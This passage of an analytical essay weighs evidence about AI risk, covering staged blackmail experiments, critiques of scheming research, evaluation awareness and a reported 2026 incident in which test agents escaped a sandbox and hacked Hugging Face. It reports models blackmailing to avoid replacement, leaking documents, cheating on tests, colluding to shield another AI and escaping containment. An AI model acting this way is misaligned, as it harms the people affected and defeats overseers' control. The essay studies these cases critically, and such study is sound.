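Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar complaint about the proposals in Amodei's September essay. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf accepts that the proposals may be good ideas but thinks they would all benefit Anthropic. He is especially doubtful about the one that would put independent evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors have power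 because the government requires banks to admit them, while voluntary evaluators would work beside much better-paid employees and might hope to join them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had carried out part of this plan in October by giving six METR staff access like that of its employees. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. This answers some of Karpf's concern about independence, but a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. His argument is about who should write and enforce the rules. If he is right, governments should give evaluators legal powers, but that would not be a reason to think the danger is smaller.

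Opponents of regulation have money at stake too. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

Charities can also gain from alarm. Kuran and Sunstein describe how American suicide hotlines encouraged the belief that suicides rise around Christmas, which is also a good time to ask for donations. The suicide rate is not unusually high then, so the claim was inaccurate, even though the people who run these hotlines want to save lives and the money they raise may well do so.

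### Weighing an interested witness

Nearly everyone with detailed knowledge of the most advanced AI has some stake in it, so ignoring witnesses who have a stake would leave very few. The likelihood ratio measures how much weight each witness's testimony deserves. The table uses invented figures for a listener who initially thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
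|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no stake | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Someone who gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Someone who loses from alarm | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |

A warning from someone who gains by giving it raises the estimate of a risk only slightly. It does not lower the estimate, because a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. People who would lose by giving a warning rarely give one, but when they do, the warning deserves attention. American courts apply similar reasoning to a "statement against interest". They may admit second-hand evidence of a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it, although the speaker could still be mistaken.

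If people would lose by speaking up about a danger, their silence is very weak evidence that the danger isn't real. In the example, they would stay silent 70% of the time even if the danger were real, so their silence lowers its estimated probability only from 10% to about 7%.

Motive matters much less when other people can check the claim. Anyone can look up how many suicides there are in December, regardless of what a hotline stands to gain. If an AI company publishes a test with its data and methods, and outsiders get the same result, nobody has to take the company's word for it. Self-interest can still affect which results the company publishes. A company that ran 20 tests and released only the most frightening or the most comforting result could mislead readers without saying anything false, so outsiders need to know how many tests it ran.

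Listeners may also be biased towards high estimates of risk. In an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, which Sunstein describes, people received a high and a low estimate of a risk, one from industry and the other from government. They treated the high estimate as more informative whichever source it came from. If people respond the same way to claims about AI, they will give a warning more weight than a reassurance backed by equally good evidence.

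Agreement between people with opposing interests can be useful evidence, because a shared motive does not explain it. Lind thought it significant that President Trump and Lina Khan both stressed existing law in September 2026. He considers Trump a friend of large technology companies, while Khan had fought them as head of the Federal Trade Commission. But Trump and Khan agreed on less than Lind suggested. Trump did not want to hinder the industry in any way, while Khan wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcing current laws.

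### A resignation and a courtroom defence

Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic appears to have been against his interest. He gave up a job at a company where even entry-level pay was around $400,000, according to advertisements Karpf had seen. Bode dismissed the warning partly because Coxon was 27 and had worked there for only four months. His inexperience is a reason to give his judgement less weight, but not to doubt his sincerity. His resignation is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right, since in a company with thousands of employees, one or two might resign in alarm even if the danger were small. If he had released test results that others could reproduce, his age and motives would hardly matter.

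In March 2026, Meta and YouTube were in court, accused of designing addictive products. Kayser-Bril reports that their experts called the evidence too weak to blame those products. A defendant would probably present such experts whether or not its products were addictive, so their appearance in court is almost no evidence either way. Their reasons are worth examining, because other researchers can read the same studies and judge whether the evidence is weak. If a company's internal study found its own product addictive, that finding would deserve far more weight than the opinion of an expert hired by either side.

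### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by company leaders themselves that AI could threaten humanity.

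The suit shows that alarm has a downside as marketing, since a company that calls its product a threat to humanity gives its opponents something to use against it. But a statement is against the speaker's interest only if the speaker could foresee the harm when making it. In 2023 executives may have expected to gain more from such warnings than they would lose. Now that they can see the legal risk, any further warnings will be somewhat more credible. If they stop giving warnings, their silence will be weak evidence about the danger, because a lawyer might advise it whether or not the danger is real.

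American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own words against it, even if those words served its interests at the time. The companies' warnings can therefore be used as evidence, but they remain opinions about what might happen. The plaintiffs cannot consistently treat the warnings as proof of danger if they also dismiss them as marketing. If the companies stand by the warnings, they must explain why they are still building the technology. They could answer that stopping alone would leave the work to less careful rivals. A court order covering all five companies would weaken that answer, though it would not bind developers in China.

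The case could also produce better evidence than the warnings provide. If it reaches the stage where each side must hand over relevant documents, the plaintiffs may obtain the companies' internal test results. Experts could then examine what the systems did without having to decide whether the executives were sincere.

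## How far a laboratory demonstration can be extended to the world

A test result can be better evidence than an executive's warning, because other people can repeat the test. But researchers choose the conditions of a test and can't control those in which a product does harm. Anyone who predicts a public danger from a demonstration is making several claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

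### Five steps from a demonstration to a public danger

Suppose an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as sending emails or changing files) deletes a company's records in a staged dispute. At least five things must be true for such agents to be a danger to companies in general.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | How people usually skip it |
|---|---|---|
| A system can behave this way. | A test that others can repeat, with full instructions and transcripts | They quote one striking transcript and leave out what the researchers did to get it. |
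| It does so without heavy prompting. | Rates across many wordings, including mild ones that leave the system an acceptable way out | They report only the wording that worked best. |
| It does so in ordinary use. | Records of real use, or tests built from real tasks | They treat the rate in a staged scenario as the rate among customers. |
| The behaviour gets past the defences in place. | Trials against the access limits, monitoring and human approval that organizations actually use | They assume there are no defences because the scenario had none. |
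| It causes harm at scale. | Incident records, and estimates of how many organizations are exposed and how much damage they could undo | They describe the worst case as if it were the expected one. |

A behaviour that is rare in ordinary use can still be harmful. If an agent deletes records once in a million tasks, a billion tasks will produce about 1,000 deletions, and the danger depends on how many of those deletions can be reversed from backups.

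The steps from a laboratory demonstration to a real-world risk also differ for misuse. A criminal will prompt a system as much as necessary, so it hardly matters whether the system would misbehave unprompted. Trials in biology and cybersecurity therefore measure how much AI helps people who are already trying to do something difficult.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment", its term for an AI agent taking harmful action, without being told to, against the organization using it. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an email assistant that could read all the messages at an invented company and send its own without approval.

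In the main scenario, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Emails showed that the company's leaders now preferred a more global approach, and that an executive would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared the new aims. The emails also showed that this executive was having an affair, but nobody told Alex to blackmail him.

The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each model. They also ran a version with the threat of replacement but no assigned goal, in which the new system had the same priorities as Alex. The table shows how often seven of the models used blackmail.

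| Model | Threat and conflicting goal | Threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. In another scenario, with a conflicting goal but no threat, all 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor, at rates from 4% to 100%. In the main scenario, direct instructions against such behaviour lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

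Anthropic disclosed that its researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They had also closed off other options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. Anthropic also acknowledged that placing the important facts close together may have encouraged the models to use the affair because it was there. It knew of no such case in real use and did not expect the scenarios to be common.

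The experiments are strong evidence that models could behave this way, and Anthropic released its code so that others could check. The scenarios also produced the behaviour in models they had not been tuned for, but small changes in the prompt's wording affected the results. Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate in the main scenario was zero, but a short addition to its instructions raised it to 12%. The experiments do not measure how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. They also do not test the usual defences, because the scenario gave Alex broad access and let it act without human approval. Anthropic advised companies to require such approval for irreversible actions.

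Some of the coverage skipped these steps. In a scenario that Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models tested cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* mentioned controlled experiments in its opening sentence, but someone who read only the headline would not know that the deaths were fictional. Fortune (2025) included Anthropic's caveat.

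At least one AI agent has since attempted similar coercion outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and judging how far the agent acted unprompted would require knowing its owner's instructions.

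The 2025 rates are also a poor guide to current models. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. This is reassuring only if the newer models would also behave better outside those tests.

### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is a paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It criticizes research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and famously signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he systematically recorded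 and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Funding for the field then collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues think the risk that AI systems scheme is serious enough to deserve better research, and they make four criticisms of the work that existed in mid-2025.

#### Anecdotes

In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Summerfield and colleagues compare such anecdotes to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out. A single bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls can show which it is.

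Researchers who look for failures can answer that a single case disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules. This is a good reason to publish the case, but it does not help estimate how often such failures happen. The blackmail experiments are less open to this criticism because Anthropic reported rates across 100 runs.

#### Missing controls

Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked a proper comparison. In one, researchers reported that models cheated at chess by altering the record of the game, but their definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which may have been bad ones. Anthropic's blackmail study did have a control, and the blackmail stopped when researchers removed the threat and the conflict.

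Even a control can mislead if researchers first search for a scenario that produces misbehaviour. Suppose they write 40 versions of a scenario and run each one 20 times, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every version. There is a 96% chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in three or more runs, a rate of at least 15%, just by luck. If they pick that version, remove the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and they may wrongly conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour. Luck can easily explain small differences like this, though not a drop in misbehaviour from 96% to zero.

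In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tried to avoid this error, which they call circular analysis. Most of them work at the same institute as Summerfield. They published their research questions in advance and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 staged settings. They varied 12 features of each setting independently, such as whether the model had a goal and whether people would review its actions. The first versions of the settings typically produced no misbehaviour, so they too had to revise them. But they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, so that the revisions would not favour any one explanation.

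Giving a model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. This supports Anthropic's finding that conflicting goals matter. However, much of the misbehaviour was mild. In one setting it was failing to send an email the user had requested, and some models had only stopped to ask for clarification.

#### Unclear theory

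A model that pursues its assigned goal by unpleasant means may be scheming or just following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert and is then given information that another is better. Its recommendations may waver between the two, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity.

Anthropic also tested a version without an assigned goal, which helps to show whether the models were following an instruction too zealously. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when Anthropic removed the goal and the conflict, as expected if it had been doing so. Claude Opus 4's rate fell only to 86%, so an assigned goal cannot explain most of its behaviour. Anthropic could not tell how much was due to a drive for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion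 of the setup, and it suspected a combination.

#### Language that implies a mind

The final criticism is of statements that models "understand that they are scheming" or are "willing" to cause harm. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to commit crimes after the show. One reply is that users mostly interact with a model in one role, the helpful assistant, so describing that role's apparent goals is useful. Another is that a blackmail email can hurt its victim even if the sender has no mind.

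The choice of words still affects what people predict. A model with a stable aim of preserving itself may resist replacement in many settings, including dull ones, while a model that is continuing a dramatic story should misbehave mainly in settings that resemble one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it made little difference whether misbehaviour would achieve anything, which is some evidence against a strongly goal-driven explanation. They caution that the models may not have detected this feature, because it was often less obvious than a threat or a conflict.

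Some researchers argue that weaker standards of evidence are justified because scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues disagree, arguing that letting the stakes influence how researchers read the evidence encourages groupthink. They concede that AI, unlike chimpanzees, becomes more capable every few months, so researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control.

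### When models recognize a test

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before acting in the blackmail scenario. In 324 of 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was a test, and in 107 it wrote that the situation was real. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called tests and 55.1% of those it called real. Staged scenarios might therefore underestimate how often the model would blackmail in real use. But the model's statement may not reflect what drove its behaviour, so the difference does not prove that recognizing a test made it behave better.

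The problem became more obvious with newer models. Fortune (2025) reported that October that, in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. It then declined to publish full results from its blackmail tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that the model often identified the scenarios as tests, so the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency.

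Researchers can check more directly whether a model is responding to the test by changing its internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour sometimes increased when Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content. In later work cited by Lynch and colleagues, suppressing the model's representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. This suggests that the original 0% was partly a response to the test. It is better evidence than the model's own statements, although the suppression might also affect behaviour in other ways. The 7% rate is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96%.

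Models can recognize a test without saying so, so counting the runs in which they mention one will miss some cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined internally distinguished tests from real use. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most of the open models surveyed almost never voiced suspicion in agentic misalignment scenarios. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, so adding lifelike detail to an implausible task may not reduce it much.

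Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues staged a dispute over an experiment at an AI company and ran it 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 in which it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other 11 models secretly interfered in one of their 220 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the model most likely to suspect a test, so it may have been reacting partly to an artificial situation.

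A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a staged result too high or too low. On balance, it has so far cast more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' stated suspicion of being tested to more refusals of harmful requests and to inflated safety scores. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that the problem increasingly affects tests for deception, and calls for giving evaluators access to models' internals.

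### Whether the test matches the claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, recommends asking three questions about any claim based on a test: what exactly the claim is, what the researchers tested, and whether the two match.

The third question is easier to answer when the claim concerns something people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, than when it concerns an abstract quality, or construct, such as intelligence or a tendency to scheme. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

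GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but weaker evidence of expertise in other sciences, which the test omits. It provides little support for a claim of general graduate-level reasoning, because nobody has shown that GPQA scores predict performance on other kinds of reasoning.

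The same questions help to sort claims about blackmail, including a reassuring one.

| Claim | What researchers tested | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Some models resort to blackmail in a staged scenario without instructions to do so. | This behaviour, in 100 runs per model | Yes |
| Threats and conflicting goals help to cause it. | Versions with and without each | Yes, for these scenarios |
| AI office assistants often blackmail people. | Invented offices with few acceptable options | No |
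| AI systems have a drive to survive. | Responses to threats of replacement | Only weakly, because other explanations fit |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 would not resort to blackmail in a real emergency. | Scenarios that it often identified as tests | No |

Salaudeen and colleagues list four other kinds of validity. A test should cover all the relevant cases, agree with established measures, hold up in other settings, and take account of what happens when people act on the results. The main weakness of staged experiments on AI misbehaviour is external validity, meaning whether their results hold up in other settings. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their careful controls do not solve this problem, since they still built their settings to bring out misbehaviour.

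The European Union's AI Act already uses test performance to help classify AI models by risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if the tests measure the wrong thing, they could give the public false reassurance about unsafe systems or lead to needless restrictions on safe ones.

### How much a staged result should change a belief

Even a well-run demonstration may be only weak evidence of a public danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI agents will seriously harm the organizations that use them, and researchers then announce that they have staged such behaviour. They had a 95% chance of succeeding if the danger is real, and still a 60% chance if it is not, because they could keep revising the scenario until something worked. The announcement should then raise the listener's estimate only from 5% to about 8%.

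In 2,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 100 and not real in 1,900. Researchers would produce a successful demonstration in 95 of the first group and 1,140 of the second. The danger would therefore be real in 95 of the 1,235 cases with a successful demonstration, so the announcement should raise the listener's estimate only from 5% to 7.7%. The increase is small because a successful demonstration is only about 1.6 times as likely when the danger is real (95%) as when it is not (60%).

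A positive result from a more demanding test would be much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers instead examine agents doing real work, without adjusting the tasks, and have a 60% chance of finding serious misbehaviour if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it is not. This test misses more real dangers, but a positive result would raise the estimated probability that the danger is real from 5% to 39%.

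Ten independent results of this kind would raise a 5% estimate to 84%. But ten studies that search for failures in similar ways are not fully independent, and the last nine may add almost no evidence.

The figures of 95% and 60% are invented, and people who disagree about AI will choose different ones. Stating the figures at least shows where people disagree. *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* calls for a likelihood ratio when people claim that an AI system might secretly pursue its own goals.

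### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to estimate the probability of each step from demonstration to danger. Suppose researchers have shown that a system can misbehave, and someone puts the probability at 0.8 that it does so without heavy prompting, 0.5 that it does so in ordinary use, 0.3 that the behaviour gets past existing defences and 0.2 that it causes harm at scale. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%.

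The 2.4% risk is far lower than any of the four estimates, so it is a useful check on a story that sounds convincing at every stage. In the earlier example of a $2 trillion harm, a 2.4% risk would justify the reporting duty, which broke even at a probability of 0.5%, but not the one-year pause, which broke even at 20%.

The product is correct only if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. People often estimate each step separately, which gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers' safety training is much weaker than they believe. The table gives the probability of each step in that case and when the training is sound.

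| Step | Weak training (20% likely) | Sound training (80% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heavy prompting | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| In ordinary use | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Past existing defences | 90% | 15% | 30% |
| Harm at scale | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| All four | 72% | 0.2% | 14.6% |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the chance that all four happen is now 14.6%, six times the product of the averages. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the training is weak. Someone who learned that agents were misbehaving in ordinary use should therefore also become more worried about the defences.

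One step can also reduce the risk by making a later step less likely. Early misbehaviour in ordinary use makes later harm at scale less likely if companies respond to it by limiting what agents can do. A critic who expects this response should be able to say who would notice the misbehaviour and what they would do about it.

The product also covers just one route to harm. If ten independent routes each had a 2.4% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.976¹⁰, or about 22%. Real routes are rarely independent, because one good defence may block several of them and one serious flaw may open several at once. Listing many vague routes can make almost any danger look likely, and dividing one route into many small steps can make it look negligible, so anyone who does either should have to support the individual numbers.

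### When a demonstration fails

A failed attempt to produce a dangerous behaviour, like a negative medical test, is reassuring only to the extent that the testers were likely to find it. In the example where testers would succeed 95% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, a failure would lower the listener's estimate from 5% to about 0.7%. If the testers had little time and those rates were 30% and 20%, a failure would lower it only to 4.4%.

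Small samples can miss uncommon behaviour. A model that misbehaves in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues used 20 runs per model for most of their scenarios and warned that this was too few to rank models. They had also developed each scenario by testing it on particular models, so a low rate for another model could mean that they had not found the version of the scenario most likely to make it misbehave.

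A technical limit can also hide a behaviour. In one experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI system had followed its instructions. Some models knowingly gave the wrong answer to protect behaviour they treated as right. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 50% of runs at first, but the limit on response length had cut off some runs before the model reached an answer. When the researchers raised the limit, the rate rose to 74.4%.

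Laboratory findings also go out of date as models change. A system's failure to complete a harmful task in 2024 is little reassurance about one that can do a day's programming in 2026. Alarming findings can become outdated too, because a new model can be safer than an old one, as Anthropic's later blackmail results suggest.

Testers can make a failed demonstration more informative by showing that their methods work. Someone else could train a model to have a hidden fault and ask the testers to find it. If they find such faults nine times out of ten and then find nothing in a current model, that is substantial evidence that the model has no fault of that kind. If they usually miss the planted faults, finding nothing in a current model is very weak evidence that it has none.

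## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the forecast built on it

In July 2026, AI agents left an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the known damage was limited. The agents had accessed several login credentials and some internal datasets. Hugging Face had found no changes to its public models, but was still checking whether the breach affected customers' data.

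Nobody staged this breach, so it is better evidence about the world than the blackmail experiments were. The agents got past the real defences of two companies, although nobody had told them to attack either. But the breach happened during a test with some of the usual safeguards off, so it does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use or how much harm they could cause. Two months later, Amodei based a forecast of a far larger disaster on the breach.

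### Four readings of the breach

The first headlines were alarming. Newport's *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?* quotes the Wall Street Journal calling the breach "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". By the autumn, commentators had settled on roughly four interpretations of it, which emphasize different facts.

| Reading | Facts it relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A long-predicted loss of control | Agents left an environment meant to hold them and attacked an outside company. | Better security might have stopped them. |
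| An ordinary security failure | OpenAI had not fully sealed or closely monitored the environment. | Weak security does not explain why the agents attacked another company. |
| A system cheating at its task | The agents were trying to get a better score. | Hacking a company was plainly not an acceptable way to do so. |
| A story distorted by human terms | Popular accounts described civilizations, excitement and death. | The break-in happened, whatever words people use for it. |

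Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that observers considered the breach the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called it the "clearest warning shot so far". Similar incidents support this reading. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system that had left its sandbox, a closed test environment. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that a version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorized access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. These cases make it less likely that the breach was a freak accident, but weak security at both companies would also explain them.

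Many security specialists fault OpenAI's precautions. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do and that its sandboxes were "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the breach negligence. He had little to gain from this criticism, since he sits on an OpenAI advisory council. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically cut critical systems off from the internet, a precaution OpenAI had not taken.

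Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system had not run amok. It had a task, and "its way out of it was to cheat". In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, an expert compared this to asking a dog to fetch a ball while leaving the garden gate open. The comparison rightly blames the owner, but the incident also showed that the system will leave its confines if it can, which would matter more with a more capable system.

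The fourth reading is mainly a response to a widely shared post in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that three secret "AI civilizations" had arisen one after another at OpenAI and that the last had taken over part of the company. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted a reply by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth objected to statements that the agents were "giddy with excitement" or had died. He argued that such language distracts people from the poor security, misleads them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

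Seth's reply is also somewhat overstated. He wrote that agents do what their code tells them to, as water runs downhill, but nobody wrote code telling these agents to attack Hugging Face. Still, his criticism suggests a useful check, which is to restate the story without the human terms and see which claims remain. "Civilization" becomes a large number of agents exchanging messages, which Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, considers fairly mundane. The claim that the agents took over part of OpenAI becomes a less dramatic but true and still serious report that they got into some of its other systems.

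### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Woodward says the system did not go rogue, because it was pursuing its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, calls it "definitely rogue" because its behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Neither man thinks it developed malicious goals, and both think OpenAI should have contained it better. They disagree about what "rogue" means, and settling that would not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

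Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* shows how much of the dispute is about how to describe the breach. It grants that OpenAI may have botched the test environment, that AI systems had cheated on tests for years, and that people already knew how well these systems could hack. It still describes the breach as a misaligned AI going rogue. Someone else could accept the same facts and call the breach a security failure.

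Other disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could settle them.

- How weak was the containment? Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, points out that METR's published investigation did not assess how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the compromise or OpenAI's planned repairs. Outsiders therefore lack an independent answer to the question that would best distinguish a careless mistake from a failure of good defences. Higgins concludes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which is likely, but the same gap prevents him from showing how badly it had failed.
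- Was the agents' cooperation unexpected? Misra says that OpenAI had rewarded them for communicating. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention a related case in which agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so. Both accounts could be right, if training encouraged a habit that the agents then carried into a setting where OpenAI did not want it.
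- Had OpenAI's models crossed its own danger line? The company's safety framework defines a "critical" level of hacking ability and promises to halt further development at that level until suitable safeguards are specified. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that the breach seemed to qualify. But the definition requires success against many well-defended critical systems, which one breach cannot establish. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked.

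Wording can still affect who is blamed for the breach. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into it. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect managers' decisions may build OpenAI's defence for it. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* made a similar complaint in August about people who build AI and then use its results to avoid responsibility. This is a good reason for an investigator to avoid the word "rogue", but it has no bearing on whether a more capable system would be more dangerous.

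### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay on 14 September, two days after Amodei's. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and say known methods would have prevented the breach. But they agree with safety researchers that the problem is urgent, because those methods may not be enough for more capable agents. They would put extra money into control, which limits what an agent can do even if it misbehaves, before alignment, which tries to make it behave as people intend.

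They admit to three mistakes in their 2025 account of AI as a normal technology. They focused on AI in widespread use and paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

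The mistake about precautions most weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's original argument, which assumed companies would keep power away from unreliable systems because failures are bad for business. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to hack another company, but it still failed to take adequate precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies are run, so that staff use existing control methods.

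They think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up, because dangerous behaviour became obvious and widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small, which gives companies a reason to change before anything worse happens.

The breach fits this hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because agents that hid their traces well would not appear among the known incidents. People outside the companies also depend on them to disclose incidents. According to *AI 185 preference cascade*, OpenAI had decided not to disclose the earlier wiki incident. Booth reported that laws in California and New York require disclosure only of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. An OpenAI employee told him that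 related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Warning signs may well come gradually, as the hypothesis predicts, but the public could still learn of them late.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the catastrophic reading because they do not think an agent outside human control is inherently catastrophic. They would still defend against each route to harm separately, as they proposed in 2025. Hacking is now an urgent route to address because agents can do it without human help, and they accept that AI may soon favour attackers over defenders. But this approach only works if someone thinks of each route in advance. They say they had not paid enough attention to the risk of an accident during testing, which is how this breach happened.

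### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of agents might do. He granted that the breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

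Amodei forecast what a swarm could do, but he did not say how likely a takeover was. The forecast rests on four assumptions, some much better supported by evidence than others.

#### Agents become much more capable

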